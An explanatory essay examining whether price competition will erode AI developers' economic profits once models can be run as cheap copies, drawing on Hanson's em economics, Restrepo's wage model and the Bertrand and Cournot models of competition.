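# Whether competition erodes AI developers' profits once models can copy themselves

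## The argument that copying destroys profit

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek train models at great expense and then sell access to them. Investors expect the largest developers to become very rich. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) reports that markets valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each in July 2026, but doubts whether the profits will come. That doubt is compatible with thinking highly of the technology, because a product can be worth trillions of dollars to the people who use it and earn its makers very little. For example, businesses of every kind have gained from cheap flights, but Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* points out that airlines typically keep only 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as net profit, often less than their cost of capital.

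A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost. If several developers have models of similar quality, each can offer as many AI workers as its computers can run, and competition may push the price of the work down to what the computers cost.

### What it means for a model to copy itself

A trained model is a file containing billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough compute (chips and time on them) can run a copy of the model, called an instance. Each new instance has all the skills of the first and needs no training of its own, whereas human workers, such as surgeons, must each be trained separately.

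Models "copy themselves" only in a loose sense here. Usually the developer's software starts new instances as customers' requests come in, and sometimes a model working on a large task starts more instances to share the work. Both are ordinary commercial deployment. The argument about profit does not depend on models copying themselves onto outside computers against their owners' wishes, which is a concern of AI safety researchers.

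An "AI worker" is one or more instances of a model doing a job that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a demanding version of such a system, one that takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and finishes them on its own, asking questions where a good employee would. The closer models come to this, the more of the labor market the argument covers.

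### Costs, profit and rent

A bakery can illustrate the five economic terms the argument uses. The *marginal cost* of bread is the cost of making one more loaf, say $1 for flour and gas. The oven is a *fixed cost* because the baker pays the same for it whether she sells ten loaves or ten thousand. If she sells a loaf for $4, she keeps $3 after the direct cost of making it, so her *gross margin* is 75 percent. She still has to pay for the oven out of that margin.

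*Economic profit* is the profit in the baker's accounts minus what she could have earned by using her time and savings elsewhere. Suppose she has $70,000 left at the end of the year, but could have earned $60,000 working for another baker and $10,000 by investing her savings elsewhere. Her economic profit is zero, so she has no reason to close the shop and others have little reason to open one. *Rent* is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. The landlord of the only shop in a busy railway station can charge the baker far more than it would take to keep the place open as a shop, and the excess is rent. Even if the baker sells a lot of bread there, most of the gain may go to the landlord.

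An AI developer's marginal cost is mainly inference, the compute that runs the model for one more task. Research and training are fixed costs. Developers can therefore have a healthy gross margin and lose money overall, and they can also report an accounting profit while earning no economic profit. *Three theses on AI value capture* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo) reports that Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and a first operating profit of around $559 million, about 5 percent of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October share-sale filing, puts cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion and commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. These figures are enough to reject the claim that developers cannot make money at all. The argument concerns the harder question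 of whether investors will earn more than they could have earned elsewhere, after commitments on that scale.

### The six premises

Stated in full, the argument has six premises.

1. **One more AI worker costs only its compute.** The developer has already paid for the training.
2. **Rival models are close substitutes.** A customer who gives the same job to two leading models gets work of about the same quality.
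3. **Customers have somewhere else to go.** Several developers sell such models, or free ones exist, and switching is easy.
4. **Compute is not scarce for long.** Suppliers build enough chips and data centers to meet demand.
5. **No developer keeps a lasting lead.** Competitors match each new model before its developer has earned much from it.
6. **Developers sell the labor and do not use it themselves.** They rent out their AI workers and leave it to customers to run law firms or drug companies with them.

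*Conclusion:* the price of AI labor falls to its running cost, and developers' economic profit disappears.

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 to review a contract, and a model can do it equally well with $3 of compute. A developer with no rivals could charge $290 and still find customers. If a second developer offers an equally good model for $200, the first might cut its price to $150. Each has a reason to keep cutting as long as the price is above $3, because a sale at $4 is better than no sale. Neither will run out of capacity, because each can run more copies of its model. The price therefore falls to $3, which saves the client $297 per contract and leaves the developers with no profit.

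In fact they do worse than that, because a price of $3 a contract leaves nothing to pay for training. If the conclusion were literally true, every company would lose its whole fixed cost, and none would knowingly invest in the next model on those terms. But economic profit can also be zero at a price well above marginal cost, if that price covers only running costs, training and a normal return to investors. Even this weaker outcome would disappoint anyone who had bought shares at a trillion-dollar valuation.

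Who gets the money also depends on which premise fails. If compute stays scarce, AI labor will stay expensive, but chipmakers may collect the difference, much as the station landlord does. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think this is likely, because developers' customers can switch at once while their suppliers each hold a monopoly. If one developer pulls far ahead, it can charge like the lone seller at $290. A developer that kept its best instances for its own use would not depend on the price of AI labor, since it would be selling contracts or medicines.

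The AI market in 2026 shows some of this pressure. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones even before the Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong new model in July. By August, OpenAI was cutting the price of one of its models by 80 percent and Anthropic was advertising a new model at half the price of its most capable one, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). This is good evidence that customers can switch developers, but weaker evidence that models are interchangeable. OpenAI made its deep cut on what it calls its "fastest and most affordable" model, and Anthropic still charged twice as much for its best model as for the new one.

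### Two sources of the argument

The best-known early version of this argument is a memo that circulated inside Google in early April 2023. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) names its author as Luke Sernau. Sernau claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" in AI. The investor Warren Buffett uses the term for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business, such as patents, a trusted brand or the low costs that come with size. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they disagreed with it.

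Sernau pointed to what outsiders had done with LLaMA, a Meta model whose parameters had leaked in March. Within weeks, university groups and hobbyists had adapted it for very little money. One version, Vicuna, cost $300 to train and reportedly matched Google's chatbot, though Sernau called the test suspect. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and that secrecy would not help because researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors and taking what they knew with them.

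The memo was a poor forecast of the next three years. Sernau thought that giant models were slowing Google down, but developers kept building them, and customers paid enough that Anthropic could expect more than $10 billion in revenue in a single quarter. The memo is still part of the debate, however. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, calls its title the main line of attack on developers' valuations. He replies that any given model does become a commodity with a falling price, but a developer that keeps releasing better models doesn't need a moat as long as it stays ahead. This reply depends heavily on premise 5. A series of short leads can be as good as one long lead, provided each earns more than it cost.

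The memo was about free models and hardly touched on labor. *AGI companies won't profit from AGI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out the argument clearly for AI that can do knowledge work in general (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Its four steps are that intelligence is valuable; that developers all have access to much the same hardware; that AI systems that improve themselves will arrive at much the same software; and that identical products sell at cost. The third step is the post's own argument for premise 2, and it goes further than most critics of AI valuations, who only observe that today's models are similar.

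The post describes three exceptions. A developer might remain the only one to reach AGI, which the post calls very unlikely. A developer might gain lasting political power during a short period of dominance, which it calls the most worrying case. Or a developer might earn back its whole investment before the others catch up. OpenAI was valued at roughly $500 billion at the time, and the post says a monopoly could plausibly bring in that much in three to six months, a rate of $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year. Valuations are now nearly twice as high, so the monopoly would have to last about twice as long or earn at about twice the rate.

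A commenter on the post pointed out that AI companies might use the AI to generate value themselves before anyone else does, which the argument doesn't account for. The reply was that companies in perfect competition have no surplus to give investors. But that assumes the companies are selling access to the AI, which is what the commenter had questioned. The list above includes premise 6 because of this gap.

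### Value created and value captured

The argument so far depends on the difference between the value a technology *creates* and the value a company *captures*. The value created is the benefit to everyone involved minus the cost of providing the technology, and the value captured is the part the company keeps. In the contract example, each review creates $297 of value whatever the price, and the price only affects how that value is divided. Water companies and farms keep people alive, as the LessWrong post notes, but that alone does not guarantee them a profit.

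Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, makes the same point with Cisco, which sold the equipment that carried the early internet. Cisco was right about the internet, but its shares fell by more than 86 percent after March 2000 and did not regain their peak until December 2025. The example is less apt than it looks, because by Graylin's own account Cisco's revenue kept growing and its net income recovered. Its shareholders lost money because they had paid too much for a profitable company, which can happen without any price competition.

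Those who expect enormous profits start from total wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded a company to help automate all work, measure the market in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* by what workers earn now, which is around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, put its total market at $28.5 trillion in its share-sale filing. Graylin, who rejects this way of thinking, infers that most of that sum must be white-collar wages, since the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on software and IT. Even Narayanan and Kapur, who doubt that selling access to models will be profitable, accept that the potential market for a company selling "digital workers" is all spending on labor. On this view, a developer needs to capture only a small share, since one percent of $60 trillion is $600 billion a year.

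But today's wages are the price of labor that nobody can copy. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which compute can do all economically valuable work, and finds that in the long run wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. If that is right, the $60 trillion is a poor guide to what AI workers' labor will sell for, because AI workers will change the price of the work.

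The revenue the AI industry needs to recover its investment depends on its profit margin. Narayanan and Kapur take estimates that the industry will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and suppose that it must earn the money back over five years. At a net margin of 5 percent, which would be high for an airline, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, or a quarter to a half of all wages worldwide. At a margin of 50 percent, it would need a tenth as much. People who agree about how useful AI will be can therefore still disagree about whether the investment will pay off.

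The premises need separate tests. "What one more AI worker costs" covers premise 1. "When rivals are forced to sell at cost" covers the theory that leads from premises 2 and 3 to the conclusion, and "What the prices of AI models show" compares that conclusion with actual prices. "How free models limit what developers can charge" and "Why software stayed profitable although copies are free" also cover premise 3. "A temporary lead and what it costs to keep" covers premise 5, and "Chips, memory and energy" covers premise 4. "Data, intellectual property and regulation" covers factors that could keep rival models different or keep rivals out of the market, which bear on premises 2, 3 and 5. "What profit margins do to safety spending" discusses the consequences, and the last section, "Who holds power if developers earn little or keep the copies for themselves", covers premise 6.

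## What one more AI worker costs

Under Premise 1, once a developer has trained a model, one more AI worker costs only the compute to run it. Copying the model's file is nearly free, but making the model and running an instance are not. The common shorthand that AI workers are free to copy conflates these three costs.

### Making, copying and running a model

The cost of making a model covers the final training run, the researchers' salaries and many experiments, some of which fail. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that around 44 percent of it went to running models and the rest to training and experiments.

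Copying a model is cheap because the file is small. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, about as much as a laptop's drive can hold.

AI labor differs from ordinary software in what the seller spends to run each copy. A word processor runs on the customer's own computer, so another copy uses none of the seller's chips or electricity. An AI model usually runs on chips that its developer owns or rents, and every token uses some of their time. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million tokens, the task cost customers $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. OpenAI's own cost was presumably lower.

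The number of AI workers a developer can run depends on its chips. Epoch AI divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI could produce in a day by the number that would match one person's working day. Based on the speed of human thought, a working day is 240,000 tokens, which gives about 80 million workers. Based on what GPT-5 used on programming tasks, it is 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A newer Epoch AI estimate puts OpenAI's total compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would raise the 7 million to roughly 11 million if nothing else had changed. These figures are imprecise, but under any of them OpenAI would need twice the chips or half the compute per task to double its workforce. Developers are doing some of both.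 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute did nearly 1.8 times as much work.

A million instances cost less than a million times as much as one, because a chip can serve many requests together, which engineers call batching. To produce a token, the chip loads the model's parameters from memory and then does arithmetic with them. When there are few requests, the loading takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chip can use the same load to serve more requests at little extra cost. According to *Minions* (2025), a paper on dividing work between a user's device and the cloud, the arithmetic starts to take longer at a batch size above 100 requests for most models and hardware. Beyond that point, the cost rises roughly in line with the number of requests. The fiftieth instance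 is therefore almost free, but a million instances cost about a thousand times as much as a thousand. Any developer with enough customers to fill its batches gets this saving, so it gives the largest developers little advantage over mid-sized rivals.

What one more task costs a developer also depends on whether its chips are busy. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites reporting that Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of its infrastructure obligations even if it doesn't use the capacity. If some of those chips are idle, another task costs Anthropic little more than electricity. If they are all busy, Anthropic has to turn away a customer to take on the task, and the real cost is what that customer would have paid, which economists call the *opportunity cost*.

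Premise 1 also leaves out the work of fitting AI into a business. Peterson points out that usage grows only as customers connect models to their own systems and redesign their work around them. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to help customers do this. A bank, for example, pays most of this cost once for each kind of job. Once it has set up one AI worker to check loan applications, the next thousand need little besides compute. The premise is therefore nearly true for a firm that already uses AI workers, but too optimistic for one adding its first.

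### Hanson's copyable minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what copying workers would do to wages. He supposed that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer before they learned to build AI from scratch. He called such a model an upload, and later an *em*, short for emulation. AI built from scratch came first, but most of his reasoning about wages applies to any skilled worker that is software.

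Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is offered money for a copy of herself. The copy would need a computer, but it would already be a trained lawyer. To use invented numbers, suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, a computer and its upkeep cost $10,000, and the upload thinks life is worth living on anything above $12,000. The copy could borrow the money for its computer, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. So could later copies. Each one adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, so the copying stops only when the wage is close to $12,000. Even if most uploads refused to make copies on these terms, a few willing ones would be enough to push wages down this far, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

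Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, put a number on the result. Once ems of about 1,000 different people compete for jobs, and engineers have found a similar number of useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to within roughly four times the cost of renting the hardware and utilities. He gave the components of the wage in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

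*wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job*

An AI developer would recover its fixed cost through the training term. If training costs $1 billion and the developer spreads it over a billion tasks, each task must bring in $1 on top of the cost of its compute. Hanson compared upload labor to software in 1994, writing that its sellers might charge well above marginal cost to recoup a large initial investment in training.

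Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models investors who keep adding machines until a machine's yearly wage equals the yearly cost of holding the computer it runs on. That cost is the computer's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices fall. If a computer costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and computer prices halve every two years, or fall about 35 percent a year, the machine earns about $4,000 a year. This gives the investor ordinary interest plus compensation for the computer's loss of value, but no economic profit. The result is the same whether the investor owns the machine outright or lends it the money.

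The gains go to people who own other things, such as land and shares in the fast-growing economy. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says all humans would have to retire, but collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a critical review by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes the humans in this scenario as "true rentiers" who hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy.

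In a passage of the book that Econlib reprinted, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. The first assumption is no obstacle for AI models, because an instance needs no income beyond its running cost. The second is a bigger problem, because every instance of Claude runs under terms that Anthropic sets, and Anthropic has no reason to let one instance undercut another. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a family of copies might centralize decisions about copying to control prices, and an AI developer is in effect such a family. So the price of AI labor falls to cost only if separate developers compete, and there are only a handful at the frontier, far fewer than Hanson's thousand.

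When nobody controls the copies, prices roughly match what Hanson expected. Meta published the parameters of its Llama 3 models, so any hosting company could run them. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compares the hosts' prices with the cost of running the models on chips rented at $2 an hour, and finds that the hosts appear to charge less than twice that cost.

### Restrepo's model

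Restrepo reaches his similar result for wages from different assumptions. In his model, compute can do physical work too, by controlling machines, and the amount of compute grows without limit. But it is finite at any one time, and chips that are busy with one task cannot do another. The cost of automating a task is therefore an opportunity cost, namely whatever the same compute would have produced elsewhere. If an hour of bookkeeping takes compute that could otherwise produce $5 worth of goods, a human bookkeeper's hour is worth $5, because that is what she saves the economy by doing the work herself. In general,

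*wage = output from one more unit of compute × units of compute needed to replicate the worker*

This formula holds for people who do the same work as AI systems. To explain what happens to everyone else, Restrepo divides work into two types. The economy needs more and more *bottleneck* work to keep growing, such as producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. If the quantity of this work stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. *Supplementary* work, which may include the arts, hospitality and customer support, can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because the number of people cannot keep pace with the growth of compute. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it pays less than the formula gives, because firms would automate it if it paid more.

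Wages therefore stop growing while output continues to grow with compute, and labor's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo shows that the share can be no larger than

*H ÷ (Q + H)*

where *H* is the compute needed to replicate all human work and *Q* is the compute the economy has. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, 10^21 for all the world's computers today and 10^54 as a long-run possibility. With eight billion people, *H* would be around 10^26 to 10^28, so by this measure the limit is a long way off. The brain may be a poor measure, however. Epoch AI notes that dividing OpenAI's compute by the brain's gives only about 100,000 digital workers, far fewer than the estimate based on tokens.

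Restrepo's model has no AI developers. AGI is a recipe for turning compute into work, and anyone can use it for free. All output then goes to wages and to the owners of compute. The model cannot be evidence that developers will fail to profit, because it assumes they have nothing to sell. It is more useful for describing who would be paid instead, though that description assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo finds that total wages end up higher than before AGI, but he concedes that the proof fails if other resources are limited. Epoch AI has published an argument that they will be, because railroads and other physical capital may be much harder to expand than AI labor. Each extra worker would then add less output than the last, wages could crash, and more of the income would go to the owners of physical capital.

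### Dividing $57

Suppose a person does a task for $60, and a model can do it equally well with $3 of compute. Both figures are within Epoch AI's ranges for an hour of programming. As in the contract example, any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and the price determines only how they split the $57.

Four parties can share it: the developer, the business that buys the work, the final consumers who buy from that business, and the owner of the compute. The $3 already includes a normal return on the chips, so anything more the owner of the compute receives is rent.

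| Situation | Price of the task | Developer | Business customer | Final consumer | Owner of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, no rivals | $59 | $56 | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Rival developers; the business has no competitors | $3 | $0 | $57 | $0 | $0 |
| Rival developers; the business has many competitors | $3 | $0 | $0 | $57 | $0 |
| The same, but chips are scarce | $50 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $47 |

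In most real cases, the developer, the business and its customers will share the gain. At a price of $20, the developer gets $17, and the business might keep $10 of its $40 saving and pass on the rest. Peterson adds that firms with the factories or distribution networks needed to bring a technology to market may keep some of the gain. The developer still has to pay for training out of its share. By Peterson's account, Anthropic had more than $8 billion in operating losses to recover from 2025, when its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion.

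The $57 will also change over time. The $3 is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. But the $60 may also fall. If people who have lost work to AI begin offering to do the task for $20, even a developer without rivals can no longer charge $59.

The gap to be divided may be small at first, depending on what has limited automation. In one of Restrepo's scenarios, compute is plentiful but no model can do the job yet, so a gap like $57 opens as soon as one can. In the other, models can already do the job but compute is too scarce. Firms automate the job only once the compute costs no more than a person, so the gap starts near zero.

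### Cheaper tasks and total spending

Developers often answer that lower prices will bring in far more business. The effect on total spending depends on the *elasticity* of demand, the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1 percent. If purchases grow by more than 1 percent, demand is elastic and total spending rises. Suppose customers buy a million tasks at $60 each, for $60 million. At $3 each, they would have to buy 20 million to spend as much. If they buy 40 million, total spending doubles to $120 million.

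Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is plummeting but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps climbing. It calls this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, found that demand was inelastic overall, although people used some very cheap, fast models for so many more tasks that total consumption soared. The overall result may understate how much price affects demand, because the expensive models were often the better ones.

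Usage can also grow without revenue growing. Peterson cites OpenAI's report that firms already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as many tokens by March 2026. Those firms had subscriptions, so the extra tokens used more compute but did not necessarily bring in more money.

Even when revenue grows, profit may not. At $3 each, the 40 million tasks bring in $120 million and cost $120 million to run. If the developer could charge $3.50 and sell almost as many, it would have nearly $20 million to put toward training. A large market spreads the cost of training over more tasks, so the developer needs a smaller margin on each one. But elastic demand does not create that margin, and the developer will struggle to keep a 50-cent margin if a rival with spare chips offers the same work for $3.10.

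## When rivals are forced to sell at cost

A rival with a 10-cent margin is a threat only if its model is as good (premise 2) and customers can easily switch to it (premise 3). Economists have two standard models of what happens to prices when both are true. In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, the price falls gradually as more sellers enter, and a market with two or three can be very profitable.

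### Bertrand's price war

Suppose that demand for AI labor follows

*P = 60 − Q*

where *P* is the price of a task in dollars and *Q* is the number of tasks sold in a year, in billions. Nobody buys at $60, and each $1 off the price sells another billion tasks. A task costs $3 of compute, as before. Two developers have identical models, each names a price, and every customer goes to the cheaper one.

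If both developers charge $22, each sells 19 billion tasks and earns $361 billion above running costs. If one of them cuts its price to $21.99, it takes the whole market and earns about $722 billion. As in the contract example, the undercutting continues until the price reaches $3. It stops there because a developer that cut further would lose money on every task, and one that raised its price would lose every customer. The developers then sell 57 billion tasks between them and earn nothing above running costs. If each spends $50 billion a year on research and training, each loses that amount every year.

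Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because it seems odd that two sellers should push the price as low as a thousand would. But a developer that foresees the price war will not spend $50 billion to join it, so the first developer stays alone and charges the monopoly price, which is $31.50 in this example. The AI market has at least three developers at the frontier, so either they did not foresee a price war or they expect something to soften it.

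### How well AI fits the conditions

Narayanan and Kapur accept that companies usually escape the paradox in practice. They argue that selling inference is an unusually pure case of it, and expect prices to approach marginal cost once the market matures. Their case rests on five conditions:

1. Customers get much the same from each seller.
2. The sellers have similar costs.
3. Each seller can serve the whole market.
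4. Sellers can change prices freely and do not collude.
5. Switching costs customers very little.

They point out that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all score near the top of hundreds of public benchmarks, so customers can see how similar the models are. They contrast this with Apple, which avoids comparisons of gigahertz and megapixels and tells customers that its products just work.

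But benchmarks may not measure what customers care about. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines usage on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, OpenRouter's users moved to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little usage. If customers had thought the models interchangeable, a better Claude should have taken business from all of them. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and programming is their largest use, so this may not hold for a bank or a hospital.

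Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, show how such differences hold prices up. In their model each customer has a personal preference for one developer or another, and each developer charges

*price = running cost + congestion premium + markup*

The congestion premium is *k ÷ (1 − u)*, where *u* is the share of the developer's capacity in use and *k* sets how costly crowding is. It is five times as high at 90 percent of capacity as at 50 percent. The markup is *t ÷ (1 − s)*, where *s* is the developer's market share and *t* measures how strongly tastes vary. If *t* is $5 per task, five equal developers each add $6.25 and twenty each add $5.26. The markup never falls below $5, however many rivals there are, because every developer keeps some customers who prefer its model. But if *t* is 10 cents, five equal developers each add only 12.5 cents. Zhang and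 Zhang set *t* by assumption, and their customers must buy from one of the developers and cannot pay a person instead.

Narayanan and Kapur argue that knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly, so developers spend similar amounts to reach a given quality. Running costs are even more similar. But they also note that OpenAI and Anthropic often rent infrastructure from the companies they compete with. As an invented example, suppose Google can do a task for $3 and a rival that rents Google's chips can do it for $5. Google can charge $4.99, serve everyone and earn almost $110 billion a year. Competition only pushes the price down to the second-cheapest seller's costs, so even a modest cost advantage can pay for a lot of training.

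Their case looks strongest on switching. Routing software lets a customer send the same request to a different developer's model with little or no new programming. According to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which draws on transactions by more than 70,000 businesses, 52 percent of those that use either OpenAI or Anthropic now use both. A business that already pays both can shift work between them in an afternoon. But the same figure counts against premise 2, since few businesses would pay for two products they thought were identical.

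Switching looked less common in older data from Azure. Demirer and colleagues found that in mid-2025 about half of firms used a single model in a given month, and that most of the others sent over 90 percent of their usage to one model. They conclude that firms were mostly experimenting with the extra models. But Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so these customers had few other developers to switch to.

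The hosting of open-weight models is the closest thing to Bertrand's market, because many companies run exactly the same model and OpenRouter lists them side by side. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 1 percent gains only about 1.1 percent more usage in the short run, whereas in Bertrand's model it would win every customer. Differences in speed and reliability may explain part of the gap, but presumably more customers also move when a price difference lasts. If they didn't, a host would make the most profit by charging about ten times its cost, and the hosts of Llama 3 seemed to charge less than twice theirs.

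The conditions on capacity and collusion need more theory. Narayanan and Kapur think that any shortage of tokens will be temporary, and that cheaper models just behind the frontier make collusion very unlikely. But developers can limit capacity without a shortage, by choosing how much to build, and can keep prices high without discussing them with each other.

### When developers choose capacity first

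In Cournot's model, each firm decides how much to supply, and the price settles where customers will buy the total. If one developer supplies 19 billion tasks, the price in dollars will be 41 minus the other's supply in billions. The other earns $361 billion by supplying 19 billion tasks at $22. It would earn $360 billion by supplying 20 billion at $21, and also $360 billion by supplying 18 billion at $23. So it chooses 19 billion, and since the first developer faces the same choice, neither wants to change. For *n* identical firms,

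*price = 3 + 57 ÷ (n + 1)*

| Firms | Price | Gross margin | Each firm's earnings before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31.50 | 90% | $812 billion |
| 2 | $22.00 | 86% | $361 billion |
| 3 | $17.25 | 83% | $203 billion |
| 4 | $14.40 | 79% | $130 billion |
| 7 | $10.13 | 70% | $51 billion |
| 8 | $9.33 | 68% | $40 billion |
| 10 | $8.18 | 63% | $27 billion |

Cournot never explained who sets the price, and AI developers set their own. But in 1983, Kreps and Scheinkman showed in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* that his result can hold even when firms set prices. In their game, two firms build capacity at the same time. Each then learns how much the other has built, and they compete on price as Bertrand described, except that neither can sell more than its capacity. The only equilibrium has the same price and quantities as Cournot's model.

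To see why, suppose the whole $3 is the cost of chips, which the developers must commit to in advance. If each has chips for 19 billion tasks, both charge $22 and sell out. Neither gains by undercutting, because it has no chips to serve the extra customers. A developer that raised its price to $23 would lose a billion tasks, and its revenue would fall from $418 billion to $414 billion. Now suppose each has chips for 30 billion tasks. Each is then tempted to undercut because it has spare chips, so no single price is stable. By Kreps and Scheinkman's formulas, the developers would keep varying their prices between $7.50 and $15, and each would earn $135 billion on average after paying for its chips. Developers who expect this commit to fewer chips. Bertrand's result returns only if each has enough chips to serve the whole market alone.

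Their result also holds when most of the cost comes later, in running the chips, as long as extra capacity costs something. It may not hold when demand is uncertain. Colleagues suggested to them that this would change the outcome dramatically, and they left the question open. The result also relies on their assumption that when the cheaper seller runs out, the remaining customers are those who value the product least. Roerade, in a student thesis on this literature, reports that Davidson and Deneckere (1986) thought Cournot's outcome unlikely and found that competition tends to be tougher.

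Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Bertrand or Cournot was right, because the answer depends on the details of the market. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI developers buy data centers before they know what demand will be, which resembles the first stage of Kreps and Scheinkman's game. But the same chips can do research or serve customers, and Amodei said research gets fewer chips when demand is higher than expected. A developer can therefore free up capacity to undercut a rival by postponing some experiments. Software improvements also let it do more work with the same chips. Capacity limits AI developers less than it limits the firms in the game, so prices are likely to be below the Cournot level. They could be far below it if developers overestimate demand and end up with idle chips.

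### How many developers the market can hold

The table stops being favorable to developers once new firms can enter. Suppose each firm must spend $50 billion a year on research and training, including a normal return to its investors. Three firms would each earn $203 billion before that expense, so others would want to enter. With seven firms, each sells about 7.1 billion tasks at $10.13. Each takes in $72 billion, spends $21 billion on compute and has just under $51 billion left, about $0.8 billion more than it needs for research and training. An eighth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to $40 billion and lose $10 billion itself, so entry stops at seven.

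Each of these companies sells its product for more than three times what it costs to run, a gross margin of 70 percent, but its economic profit is only about 1 percent of revenue. A high gross margin therefore refutes the claim that competition will push the price all the way down to $3, but not the weaker claim that competition will erode developers' profits. Refuting the weaker claim would take a developer that earns more than all its costs, including the cost of its next models, for years without attracting enough competition to end those profits.

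Free entry does not always push profit so close to zero, because the number of firms must be a whole number. If the fixed cost is anywhere between $130 billion and $203 billion, the market holds exactly three firms. Each earns almost nothing at the top of that range but $73 billion at the bottom, where a fourth firm still could not cover its costs.

### Amodei's case for a few profitable firms

Amodei told Patel that he expects three or perhaps four companies to share the AI market, as in cloud computing. A newcomer might need $100 billion to enter, and its entry would lower the margins that attracted it. He argued that with so few firms, the industry will settle into a Cournot equilibrium, with margins above zero but not astronomical. He expects models to differ more than cloud services do, which would raise margins further.

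The entry example supports part of this. With a fixed cost of $200 billion, the market holds three firms, the price is $17.25 and the gross margin is 83 percent, but each firm earns only $3 billion after paying its fixed cost. Expensive entry explains why there are few firms and why their gross margins are high, but it doesn't by itself explain large profits, because the firms already in the market have to pay the same costs.

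Amodei's better reason is that a newcomer needs skill as well as money. An investor who puts up $100 billion is also betting that the newcomer can do all the difficult things existing developers have learned to do. Suppose a newcomer spends $50 billion for an even chance at a competitive model. It will enter only if success would bring in at least $100 billion. A fourth successful firm would bring in $130 billion and a fifth only $90 billion, so entry stops at four. Each of the four then makes $80 billion a year after its fixed cost. This profit is a rent on scarce skill, and some of it may go to the skilled researchers.

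Patel doubted that developers would keep such profits. In a simplified example, Amodei described a company that spends $100 billion on compute, half to serve customers and half for research, and takes in $150 billion. Its gross margin is two-thirds and its profit is $50 billion. Patel asked why it would not put that profit into research too. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, so raising its share of the compute from 50 to 70 percent would produce only a slightly better model. But if many customers will switch for a slightly better model, a small improvement can be worth a great deal to a developer, and its rivals will have to match the spending.

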